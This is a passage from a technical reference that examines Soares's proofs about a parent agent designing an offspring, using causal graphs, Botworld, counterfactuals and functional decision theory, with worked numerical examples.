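*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) proves a general version of this. If an action can affect an outcome, the causal graph and the joint distribution do not determine its effect unless every value of the action is guaranteed a positive probability. Even this guarantee may not be enough. The best machine waits only in storms, so waiting has probability 0.4 overall, but the data include no cases of waiting in clear weather. If waiting in clear weather is worth x, always waiting is worth 0.6x + 0.2. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, always waiting could be worth anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and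 the joint distribution does not determine whether it is better than the parent's fallback, which is worth 0.45.

For a graph with a third variable that must be taken into account, as the weather must be here, Chen and Darwiche's sufficient condition is that every action has a positive probability at every value of that variable. A deterministic offspring cannot satisfy this condition, because in each weather one of its actions has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Shpitser and Pearl, who want to compute effects from the graph and the distribution, exclude such cases by requiring each action they consider to have a positive probability given its causes.

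The tables of a Bayes net must cover even settings that never occur, so the parent has to supply a number for waiting in clear weather. The definition guarantees that this number exists, but the parent has to make sure it is accurate.

To fill in the row for an action this machine never takes, the parent needs knowledge of how the world works that does not come from watching the machine. Pearl justifies using the tables this way on the grounds that each one represents a stable mechanism, which remains constant unless something specifically alters it. Suppose ice covers the remote site and melts by itself on half of all clear days. Waiting on a clear day is then worth 0.5 for any machine, and a parent that understands the ice can fill in the row for waiting without ever seeing a machine wait.

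### Whether anything counts as setting the action

The formula also assumes that every table except the one for the action stays the same. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls this property modularity and gives the example of a garden hose. Turning on the hose wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it. The paper adds that without modularity there is no do-calculus, the set of rules for reasoning about interventions.

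Inside a model, modularity holds by definition. It is harder to say which events in the world correspond to the model's interventions. The parent's own action is a fairly clear case, since the parent can either build the machine or leave it unbuilt. But nobody makes the machine wait in clear weather, and somebody could do so in several ways. An engineer could cut the power to the drill, hold it still or load a different program. Cutting the power might also turn off a heater that the machine needs, and so would do more than set the action.

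Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how easily this problem leads to circular reasoning. In their example, Sofia is sure that A causes B, and Omar tests her prediction about what will happen if he sets B to 5. He does something that makes B equal to 5, but the results don't match her prediction. Sofia replies that he must have changed A as well, and tells him to try again. When the results finally match, she takes this as confirmation. But she counts an attempt as an intervention on B only if it leaves the distribution of A unchanged, so any attempt she counts is bound to agree with her prediction.

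The same thing could happen with the machine. Suppose an engineer makes it wait on a hundred clear days and it succeeds on only ten of them, although the table gives waiting a value of 0.5. The table may be wrong, or the engineer may have changed something besides the action. If the parent accepts only the trials that match the table, no trial can count against it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under the natural reading of "intervention", every causal net with the right joint distribution makes correct predictions about interventions. They also prove that no reading satisfies four intuitive requirements without being circular. They then describe five readings that allow experiments to refute a model, though these may violate one or more of the requirements.

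Soares's proof still holds despite this result, because it takes the graph as given. But "the value of waiting in clear weather" is incomplete until the parent settles what would count as making the machine wait. The choice is often harmless. If cutting the power, holding the drill and changing the program all lead to success about half the time, the parent can use any of them. The values don't have to match closely either, since the proof works with any value between about 0.417 and 0.9 for the best machine.

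### Botworld as a causal graph

Soares shows that suitable graphs exist by using Botworld, a simulated world of robots on a grid that he and Fallenstein designed for studying self-modifying agents. MIRI explained when it released Botworld that the robots' internal computations are part of the environment, so the world can interfere with them.

*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) gives Botworld's rules as a program. A square on the grid can hold robots and items. Each robot has a frame, an inventory, a processor and a memory made up of registers. At each step, the world reads a command from every robot's output register. A robot can move, lift or drop an item, inspect or destroy another robot, build a new one, or pass. After the commands take effect, each robot receives an input describing what happened in its square, and runs its program for as many ticks as its processor's speed allows.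 The command it leaves in its output register takes effect at the next step. *Exploring Botworld* describes an update that separates these two phases in the code and calls a square's state between them an "event".

The causal graph has five kinds of node:

| Node | One for each | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Position and time | What the square contains |
| Event | Position and time | The square partway through the step |
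| Robot | Position, processor and time | The robot with that processor, or nothing if it isn't there |
| Input | Position, processor and time | What that robot observes |
| Computation | Position, processor, time and tick | That robot after running its program for that many ticks |

A causal graph has a fixed set of nodes, but robots move and new ones appear. Soares therefore gives every processor in the world a robot node in every square at every time step. Most of these nodes are empty, since each processor can be in only one square at a time. On a grid of nine squares with four processors, each running for ten ticks, a single time step has 9 square nodes, 9 event nodes, 36 robot nodes (at most four of which contain a robot), 36 input nodes and 396 computation nodes.

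The arrows follow the order of events within a step. Each event depends on its square and on the robots in that square and neighboring squares. The event determines the square's next state and the inputs of the robots there. Arrows run from a robot's earlier state and its input to its first computation node, from each tick to the next, and from the last tick to the robot node for the following time.

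Building an offspring changes an empty robot node into a full one. The parent's command lists the new robot's parts, which must include exactly one frame and one processor, and the contents of its memory. The parent is the robot node for its own processor at time t, and the offspring is the node for the new processor at time t + 1. The offspring's observation is the input node between them. A robot rewrites itself the same way, except that the offspring's node belongs to the parent's own processor.

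The graph seems to need one more arrow than Soares lists, from the event to the new robot's first computation node. This arrow would have to carry the robot's program, because the input that a new robot receives in the published code does not contain the program.

Because the rules are deterministic, a parent that knows them can prove the installation condition. It has to show that the parts are in its square and form a complete robot, that no other robot in the square will try to use one of those parts in the same step, and that the program fits, since the code empties any register whose intended contents exceed its limit. If these conditions hold, the new robot will have the intended program, and its next state will be whatever that program computes from its input. Soares doesn't write out this proof, but states that a parent with enough knowledge of the rules could give it, and that the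 structure of the graph is also well suited to proving the condition on the fallback policies.

A parent that knows the rules also knows the outcomes of actions its offspring does not take. Botworld's program specifies what happens after every command in every situation, including commands that no robot ever gives, so a parent there can look up the consequences of passing as easily as those of lifting an item. Few parents outside a simulation have a complete list of rules.

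Botworld comes close to guaranteeing modularity as well. The world reads the command from a robot's output register and carries it out the same way whichever program wrote it. The parent can therefore set the robot's action to "pass" by changing only that register. The exception is the inspect command, which lets one robot read another's memory. The world empties the output register first, so the inspector can't read the command there, but the inspector's input also lists what every robot in the square did. The inspector could therefore find that a robot did nothing although its program would have made it act.

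Other robots can also prevent an installation. If two robots in the same square try to use the same processor in the same step, the code interrupts the build and the parts stay where they are. A parent that assigns such a conflict even a small probability cannot prove the installation condition, which requires a probability of exactly 1.

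## When installing the offspring's program can fail

Soares's second proof drops the requirement that installation be certain. He notes that in most realistic environments, cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents competing for the same node could prevent the parent from installing the program. The parent can allow for this by showing that the attempt to install the program, including the chance of failure, is worth at least as much as the parent's own fallback.

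In this proof, installation succeeds if the offspring's action is the one its policy prescribes, A′ = π′(O′), and fails if the action is anything else. The parent must still prove that the offspring has the right design and that its theory T′ is sound. The condition on the fallback policies becomes, in Soares's numbering,

(13) E∗ + Pₒₐ(success) · Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := πfb(o))],

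where E∗ stands for Pₒₐ(failure) · Eₒₐ[U | failure], and the subscripts again mean that the parent has observed o and taken action a. E∗ is the contribution of the cases in which installation fails. For the other cases, the parent supposes that the offspring follows its fallback policy.

The proof then has five lines:

(14) Eₒₐ[U] = E∗ + Pₒₐ(success) · Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))]

(15) = E∗ + Pₒₐ(success) · Σ Pₒₐ(o′ | success) · Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))]

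(16) ≥ E∗ + Pₒₐ(success) · Σ Pₒₐ(o′ | success) · Eₒₐ[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′fb(o′))]

(17) = E∗ + Pₒₐ(success) · Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′fb(O′))]

(18) ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := πfb(o))].

Line (14) separates success from failure, and line (15) splits the successes by observation. (Soares leaves O′ = o′ out of the last factor in (15) and (16), but it is necessary for the argument.) The remaining lines follow the proof for the case where installation is certain, and the last step is condition (13).

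If installation fails with probability 0.1, independently of everything else at the site, and a failed machine achieves nothing, the numbers are the same as those for the falling rock in Fallenstein and Soares's proof. The parent may then build the best machine.

### The faulty step

Soares justifies line (14) "by simple expansion" on whether installation succeeds. Splitting an average into two cases gives

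Eₒₐ[U] = Pₒₐ(failure) · Eₒₐ[U | failure] + Pₒₐ(success) · Eₒₐ[U | success].

Line (14) has the right term for failure, but it uses Eₒₐ[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] where it should use Eₒₐ[U | success]. The second expression averages utility over only the cases in which installation works, while the first averages over all cases, supposing that the offspring is made to follow its policy even where installation would have failed. The two averages are equal if nothing that causes failure also affects utility, and usually differ otherwise.

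This example comes from this reference, not from Soares. With probability 0.2, independently of the weather, interference makes installation fail. The failed machine achieves nothing, although a working machine would have been certain to succeed in that case whatever it did. Without interference, installation works and the usual values apply. The parent is considering a machine that always waits, so its policy is the same as its fallback policy. A failed machine is inert, which counts as a different action from waiting.

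| | Interference (0.2) | No interference (0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| If something made the machine wait in every case | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Condition (13) takes its value from the bottom row and multiplies it by the probability of success:

0.8 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0) = 0.48.

Since 0.48 is more than 0.45, the condition holds. The other conditions hold too, because a machine that always takes its fallback action doesn't rely on any proofs, and the parent can choose a T′ that it knows to be sound. The parent therefore concludes from the proof that building is worth at least 0.45. But building is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the parent would do better to follow its own fallback.

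The mistake comes from the 1.0, which is the value for a working machine during interference. No such machine exists, but the intervention includes that value in the average.

Common causes can also make the condition too strict. Suppose the interference is a burst of radiation that would also have ruined a working machine. Making the machine wait in every case would then be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Condition (13) would multiply this by 0.8 again to get 0.32, so the parent would be counting the radiation twice. If its own fallback were worth 0.35, it would reject a machine worth 0.40, but it would not approve a bad one.

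The dangerous cases are those in which installation tends to fail when conditions would be good for a working offspring. Such cases are plausible when other agents are competing for control, since a rival has most to gain from seizing the machine where the job is easy. Confusing the two averages can reverse a ranking. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a medical example in which doctors give one treatment to the oldest patients, none of whom recover, and another to everyone else. The second treatment has the better record, but more patients would recover if everyone got the first than if everyone got the second.

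The weather can be a common cause too, but the parent can correct for it. Suppose there is no interference, but installation fails in half of all storms. Failure still has probability 0.2, and 75% of successful installations now happen in clear weather. Given success, the best machine's value is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, while its value under intervention is still 0.74. Line (15) weights each kind of weather by its probability given success, so it gives the correct total of 0.64. Line (14) should equal line (15) but gives 0.592. A parent avoids this error if it uses the weights from line (15) throughout, including in condition (13), but it can't make the same correction for interference that the offspring doesn't observe.

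### What would have happened, given success

Later in his report, Soares relates his proof to Fallenstein and Soares's and defines the offspring's expected utility differently:

EU′(o′, a′) = Eₒₐ[U | A′ = π′(O′), O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)].

This definition adds the condition that installation succeeded. He says the proof is precisely the same as the one above, but condition (13) and the lines after it leave success out of the values they assign to the offspring's actions.

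In the interference example, the added condition gives the right answer. If installation succeeded, there was no interference, so waiting is worth 0.5 in either weather. The parent's estimate is then

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40,

and it refuses to build. The factor of 0.8 is missing from Soares's definitions, which set P′(o′) to the probability of the observation given success, but it appears in his line (15), and Fallenstein and Soares's premises require it.

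With that factor restored, the definition also repairs the faulty step. *Causal Inference in Statistics*, a textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), states a consistency rule that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. For the action the offspring takes, EU′ is therefore the average utility given success and the observation. Adding up the cases then gives the true value of building, as Fallenstein and Soares's premise (1) requires.

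The offspring also has to use the new definition. Suppose interference has probability 0.3 and, when it occurs, a working machine would succeed if it dug and fail if it waited. In a storm, the plain value under intervention is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44 for digging and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for waiting. An offspring that compares these numbers will dig. But any offspring that is running has escaped interference, so digging is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.5.

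The formula for EU′ looks contradictory, however, because a condition in do-notation normally describes the world after the intervention. For the best machine in clear weather, the condition A′ = π′(O′) then means that the machine digs, while do(A′ := wait) makes it wait. The condition therefore has probability zero, and the expected value is undefined. For the machine that always waits, do(A′ := wait) guarantees that the condition holds, so the condition gives no information about interference. Waiting is then worth 0.6 again, and the parent wrongly approves the machine.

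To get 0.5, the parent has to take the steps in the other order. It supposes that installation succeeded, works out what this implies about the circumstances, and only then changes the action. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss a driver who has spent an hour on Sepulveda Boulevard and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. The hour is evidence about that evening's traffic, but it is not the driving time on the freeway. They call the do-operator "too crude" to separate the actual time from the hypothetical one, and use different symbols for the two. In the same way, we can write U(a′) for the utility that would result from setting the offspring's action to a′. Then

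EU′(o′, a′) = Eₒₐ[U(a′) | A′ = π′(O′), O′ = o′].

The condition now describes what the offspring really does, and U(a′) describes what would follow if it did something else.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The three levels of Pearl's ladder, seeing, doing and imagining, are also called association, intervention and counterfactual, the names he uses in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) matches each level with a type of model, and each step up requires stronger assumptions. For the best machine in clear weather, with interference as in the original example, the levels give three different answers about waiting:

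| Level | Question | Model | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do machines that wait succeed? | Bayes net | Undefined, since none wait |
| Intervention | How often would machines succeed if something made them all wait? | Causal graph | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual | How often would the machines that dig have succeeded if they had waited? | Structural causal model | 0.5 |

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example where all three answers are defined. A soccer player near the goal shoots only if healthy. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each is healthy half the time. A coach watching the game doesn't know whether the player is healthy. If the player shoots, the coach can infer that the player is healthy, and the chance of a goal is 1/2. If the coach makes the player shoot, the player may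 be unhealthy, and the chance is 1/4. If the player doesn't shoot, the coach can infer that the player is unhealthy, so the chance that a shot would have scored is 0.

EU′ belongs to the counterfactual level, where Park and Lee place any distribution of outcomes under one treatment among people who actually received another. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that a question about intervention uses only the altered mechanism, while a counterfactual can combine it with the original one. EU′ uses the original mechanism to determine when installation succeeds and the altered one to determine what waiting would then achieve.

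*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that counterfactual questions are usually about something that has already happened. The parent asks its question before it builds anything, so a causal graph was enough when installation was certain. When installation can fail, the parent also has to ask how the offspring that do get installed would fare if they acted differently.

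Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, give a procedure for answering such questions with a structural causal model. It rests on the assumption that the noise terms, which represent all the outside influences on the variables, have the same values in the real and the hypothetical case. For the best machine in clear weather, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the noise. Installation succeeded, so there was no interference. Success provides no evidence about the remaining noise, which determines whether a working machine succeeds.
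2. Intervene. Replace the equation for the machine's action with A′ = wait, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Predict. Without interference, waiting in clear weather succeeds with probability 0.5.

If the parent skips the first step, interference keeps its original probability of 0.2, and the answer is 0.6.

### Why a causal graph may not be enough

The first step requires a model of what success implies about the noise. The tables of a Bayes net don't supply this, just as they didn't settle whether waiting would have worked after a failed dig. In an example from Balke and Pearl, there is a 0.9 probability that Bob goes to a party if Ann goes, and the same probability that he stays away if she does. One evening both stay away. If he misses parties that she attends only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the chance that he would have come if she had is 90%. If the only reason is that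 he is sometimes angry with her and does the opposite of what she does, the chance is 100%, because his absence that evening shows that he wasn't angry.

The parent faces this problem if its graph has no node for interference. Suppose it knows from experiments that machines made to wait in clear weather succeed 60% of the time, but not which of them would otherwise have failed to install. Let x be the value of waiting for the machines that would have installed successfully, and y the value for the rest. Then

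0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6.

Since y could be anything from 0 to 1, x could be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. Every value in this range fits the same observations and the same experiments on the machine's action.

The difference can determine whether the parent builds. The best machine waits in storms, so its value there is 0.5 by the consistency rule. If its fallback policy replaces its real one, the attempt is worth 0.8 × (0.6x + 0.4 × 0.5), which is 0.40 if x is 0.5 and 0.52 if x is 0.75. The parent's own fallback is worth 0.45, so the parent would build in the second case but not the first. If that fallback were worth 0.40 or less, the parent could approve the machine without knowing x exactly.

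Balke and Pearl compute similar bounds for clinical trials in which some patients don't take the treatment that doctors assign them. Their graph closely resembles the parent's, since the assignment corresponds to the parent's attempt to install a program and the treatment a patient takes corresponds to what the offspring does. Hidden factors may affect both whether patients comply and how they respond, so the patients who refuse a treatment may be the ones it would have harmed.

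In a better experiment, an engineer could install the program in many machines, keep only those in which it took hold, and make them wait in clear weather. Their success rate would be x. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make a similar point about giving patients insulin on top of whatever level they already have. The result may not be predictable from standard experiments that set everyone to the same level, but an experiment designed for the purpose can measure it. Such experiments aren't always possible, and Park and Lee stress that a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition even when nobody can test it.

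The engineer's experiment also suggests a better graph, with a separate node for whether the program took hold, placed before the machine's action. In this graph, setting the action can't affect whether installation succeeded. According to Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, it then makes no difference whether we condition before or after the intervention. The formula for EU′ no longer seems contradictory and expresses an ordinary question about intervention, though the parent still needs correct values for the machines in which the program took hold.

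### What is enough

The parent doesn't need counterfactuals if installation failure and utility have no common cause other than the observations it uses to split the cases. Schulte and Poupart prove more generally that if every hidden cause of an action affects nothing else, then once we know the action's other causes, an outcome has the same probability whether we observe the action, set it, or ask what it would have led to in a case where the agent did something else. In a version of their soccer example in which health affects only the decision to shoot, all three probabilities are 1/2. Similarly, if only random faults in the installer cause failure, learning that the program was installed gives no evidence about the site, so the parent can use the value of waiting under intervention.

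If there may be a common cause, a structural causal model that includes it is enough. The parent can use the model to infer which circumstances go with a successful installation, then work out what each action would achieve in those circumstances. In the interference example, the parent doesn't need to know that a working machine would have scored 1.0 during interference, because no machine works then.

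## Treating the offspring's action as the output of a program that others can read or run

In the examples so far, setting a machine's action gave the same answer as changing its program, because each program affected the world through only one machine. But a parent may load the same program into several machines, and an inspector may read or run the code in advance to predict what a machine will do. The program's output then also affects what the other machines do and what the inspector predicts.

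In an example made up for this reference, a parent loads one program into two identical machines and sends them to opposite ends of a damaged pipe. The machines make the same observations and can't communicate. Each can repair its end or leave it alone. Utility is 1.0 if both repair, 0.4 if neither does, and 0.3 if only one does, because a single repair uses up parts without stopping the leak. The program leaves the pipe alone, and the parent wants to know what repairing would have been worth.

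| What the parent supposes | First machine | Second machine | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (what really happens) | Leaves it | Leaves it | 0.4 |
| The first machine's action is "repair" | Repairs | Leaves it | 0.3 |
| The program's output is "repair" | Repairs | Repairs | 1.0 |

An intervention on the first machine's action node gives 0.3. Neither machine's action causes the other's, so the second machine still does nothing.

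The argument for 1.0 is that two working machines running the same program on the same input must do the same thing, so the outcome worth 0.3 can occur only if one machine malfunctions or somebody tampers with it. That outcome doesn't matter to whether the program should return "repair", because a program that returned "repair" would do so on both machines.

The choice between these values can change what the machines do. Suppose they repair the pipe by default, and leave it alone only if they can prove that doing so is at least as good as repairing it. With the value from the action node, they need to prove that 0.4 ≥ 0.3, which they can. Both machines then leave the pipe alone, and the parent gets 0.4. With the value from the program's output, they would need to prove that 0.4 ≥ 1.0. They can't, so both machines repair the pipe and the parent gets 1.0.

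A machine that is unsure about the other one can make the same mistake. If it treats the other machine's choice as independent of its own and gives the other a probability p of repairing, it values repairing at 0.3 + 0.7p and leaving the pipe alone at 0.4 − 0.1p. Repairing looks better only if p is more than 1/8. Two machines that both start with an estimate below 1/8 do nothing, which confirms their estimates.

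Whether 0.3 or 1.0 is the right number depends on what someone can change. An engineer who can reach only one machine should leave that machine alone, but a programmer who can edit the file before anyone copies it should make it repair. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes this point with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other copy cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. An agent that intervenes on its own action therefore defects, and so does its copy.

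They then let the agent rewrite itself before and after the copying. Beforehand, an agent that reasons causally has reason to make itself cooperate, because the change will reach both copies. Afterward, it no longer has that reason, even though its preferences are the same, because each copy treats the other as independent. So even a parent that evaluates its own choices by causal interventions has reason to build offspring that evaluate theirs differently.

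### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, extended causal graphs to cover such cases. His graphs represent uncertainty about the outputs of abstract computations, including the agent's decision. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of the theory, advises an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of its computation, "including the output of all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". According to a passage from the summary quoted in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), the choice also determines the results of other computations that depend on this one. For example, if an inspector's software runs the machines' program and prints a report, a different choice would also change the report.

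*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes an agent that conditions on the initial state of its computation and draws no further conclusions about what led to that state. The agent then recalculates everything that follows from the output, including facts it already knows. In the pipe example, the parent would not revise its beliefs about who wrote the program or how bad the leak is, but it would suppose that the second machine repairs, even if it had already watched that machine do nothing. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which introduced updateless decision theory, likewise describes the agent as source code that must choose an output string.

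Functional decision theory is a later version of the same idea. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. They use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between a function and every physical system that computes it. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ, so someone who reads one display can infer what the other shows.

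Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. But ordinary causal dependence does count. A scribe who copies the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

In this theory, an agent intervenes on a different node. Let V be the value of the outcome, x the agent's observation, P its probability distribution and G its graph. Causal decision theory picks the action a that maximizes

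E[V | do(Act := a), Obs = x],

and functional decision theory picks the one that maximizes

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) := a)].

The node Act represents what one body does, while the node FDT(P, G, x) represents what the decision procedure returns for the model (P, G) and observation x, wherever it is computed. A parent can evaluate its offspring the same way by including a node π′(o′) for the output of the offspring's program on input o′. The parent then uses do(π′(o′) := a′), which sets that output, instead of do(A′ := a′), which sets one machine's action.

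Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that updates P on the supposition that a given logical sentence is true. They did not know how to define one, so they assumed they were given a graph showing how each logical fact affects everything else and applied Pearl's do-operator to it.

They also consider having an agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, which is at least possible, instead of supposing that a function returns something it does not. They argue that this does not help if someone has predicted the function the agent really uses. The agent would have to imagine the prediction changing as well, and for that it needs to know how the predictor would behave if the real function returned something else.

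The parent's case is easier in one respect, because loading another program is an ordinary physical event. If the parent edits the file before copying it, the change affects both machines, but not the report of an inspector who analyzed the original file a year ago. That report would differ only if the original program returned something different.

### Two attempts at a formal version

A counterpossible is a logically impossible supposition. One example is supposing that a deterministic program returns "repair" on a given input when it actually returns something else. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try to formalize reasoning about such suppositions, first with graphical models and then with proof search, and find both methods unsatisfactory.

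One approach uses a graphical model in which each algorithm has its own logical node, with arrows to the physical actions it determines. To evaluate an action, the agent sets its algorithm's node to that action, carries the change through the graph and records the expected utility. It does this for every available action and chooses the one with the highest. In the pipe example, one node has arrows to both machines' actions, so setting it to "repair" gives an expected utility of 1.0.

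But the modeler has to draw the graph, which requires recognizing when two physical processes run the same algorithm, even if one program is disguised or in an unfamiliar language. The modeler must also recognize imperfect copies, such as an opponent Soares and Fallenstein describe that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the second machine at the pipe behaved this way, a program that returned "repair" would be worth 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. If the program returned "leave it" and only the first machine's action were changed to "repair", the value would be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, because the second machine would still repair only a fifth of the time. A parent's fallback worth 0.45, as in the earlier examples, lies between these two values.

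The modeler must also know how a change at one logical node affects the others. If an algorithm calls the offspring's program, changing the program's output clearly affects the algorithm. It is less clear how the change should affect an agent that acts on a rough model of the program without containing a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein have no general account of how changing one logical fact would affect another.

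**Proof search.** The second method doesn't need a graph. The environment is itself an algorithm, E(), which contains the agent's algorithm, A(), and returns an outcome. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it tries every action a and looks for a proof of

A() = a → E() = o

in Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. It returns the first action for which there is a proof.

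Suppose the machines at the pipe used this procedure. The best outcome is 1.0. Both machines' actions are outputs of A(), so there is a proof that the outcome is 1.0 if A() returns "repair". The procedure therefore returns "repair". Nobody has to specify where the copies of A() are, because the proof must cover every copy in E().

No computer could run the procedure in general, because it requires determining whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. They are more concerned that the procedure needs a provable outcome for each action. It therefore has trouble with random environments and with other agents that are searching for proofs about it.

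They also discuss a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev in which the procedure does badly even though it can predict its opponent perfectly. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It would have done better if it could not have predicted the human.

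The method is least reliable when a parent asks about an action its offspring does not take. An "if" statement with a false first half is true, so a proof that a program does not repair also yields a proof that if it repairs, the best outcome follows. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that the procedure avoids such errors when it evaluates its own actions, but a parent is evaluating a different program. A machine whose program always returns "leave it" is not very different from a rock with the word "Low" written on it, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a rock is an agent and how complex an algorithm must be to count as one.

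### What the world model must add

To get 1.0 in the pipe example, a parent needs to add a node for the program or its output to its causal graph of the two machines, with arrows from that node to everything that depends on it. The parent also needs a rule for which computations count as the same, because that rule determines where the arrows go.

Suppose the first machine does nothing because its program returns "leave it", and the second machine does nothing for one of these reasons:

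| Why the second machine does nothing | Utility if the first machine's program returned "repair" |
|---|---|
| It runs the same file on the same input | 1.0 |
| It runs the same file, but may observe different weather | 0.72, if only the output for clear weather changes |
| It runs another team's program, which computes the same function | 1.0 if this counts as the same computation, otherwise 0.3 |
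| It has no tools | 0.3 |

In the second row, the first machine observes clear weather, and the second machine does too with probability 0.6. If the parent changes only what the program returns in clear weather, repairing is worth 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the parent changes the whole policy to "always repair", the value is 1.0 again. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer having an agent choose a whole policy, though they use single outputs in most of their paper for simplicity.

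Both machines leave the pipe alone in every row, so the parent can't tell from their behavior which value is right, just as it couldn't learn the value of waiting in clear weather from a machine that always digs. It can inspect the second machine to find out whether it has tools, but no inspection of the machines will show whether two teams' programs should count as one computation.

### Policies with nodes of their own

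*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more precise way to represent policies in causal graphs. It divides a model's variables into object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables describe what happens, such as the weather or a machine's action. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its object-level causes. The mechanism variable of a decision is the agent's policy.

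In their example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and the mouse knows this before it settles on a policy, it goes left and still finds the cheese with probability 0.7. If it has already settled on going right, its chance falls to 0.3.

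The graph shows this difference through arrows between the mechanism variables. An arrow runs from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's policy, because the mouse would adopt a different policy if it knew the cheese was usually elsewhere. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that in games such arrows reflect assumptions about how rationally each agent chooses its decision rule.

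Agents can adapt to an intervention only if it happens before they choose their policies. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) illustrates this with a helper agent that gives feedback to a learning agent. Someone changes the helper so that it always approves. If the learner doesn't know about the change, the modeler sets the helper's decision and leaves the learner's policy unchanged. If the learner does know, the modeler sets the helper's policy, and the learner may choose a different policy in response. A parent has to make the same distinction when it supposes that its offspring behaves differently. A rival that reads the offspring's program before making its own plans could respond to the change, but a rival with fixed plans could not.

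Kenton and colleagues also use these graphs to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would work the same way if someone turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Similarly, a machine with a fixed program is not an agent by itself, but it is one together with the parent that wrote the program.

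Even when each machine has its own policy node, the value of repairing in the pipe example depends on how the graph is drawn. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe two ways to draw it for two agents that run the same source code. In the physical version, the source code is a common cause of both policies. An intervention on one policy changes the compiled program in one machine only, so repairing is worth 0.3. In what they call a logical-causal model, an arrow runs from one agent's policy to its twin's. The intervention then changes how the code compiles everywhere, so repairing is worth 1.0.

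A parent can also get 1.0 from the physical version by intervening on the source code instead of on either policy. The parent edits the file before both machines compile it, which involves nothing impossible. It can therefore use an ordinary causal graph for copies of one file. It needs the logical version for programs that compute the same function but have no common source, and for reports others have already made about the original program.

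### Which other facts change with the output

The main objection to this approach is that no accepted rule determines which logical facts change along with a program's output. Suppose the program at the pipe adds two costs, 6288 and 1048, and repairs only if the total is under 7000. The total is 7336, so the program does not repair. Nearby, a valve controller with unrelated software adds the same two numbers and opens a valve if the total is under 7000. Opening the valve would flood the site and reduce the utility to 0.

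The value of repairing depends on how we suppose the program came to return "repair". If we suppose that the sum was smaller, which contradicts arithmetic, the valve would have opened, and repairing is worth 0. If we suppose that the sum was the same but the program's last step came out differently, which contradicts its code, the valve would have stayed shut, and repairing is worth 1.0. The code doesn't determine which supposition to use.

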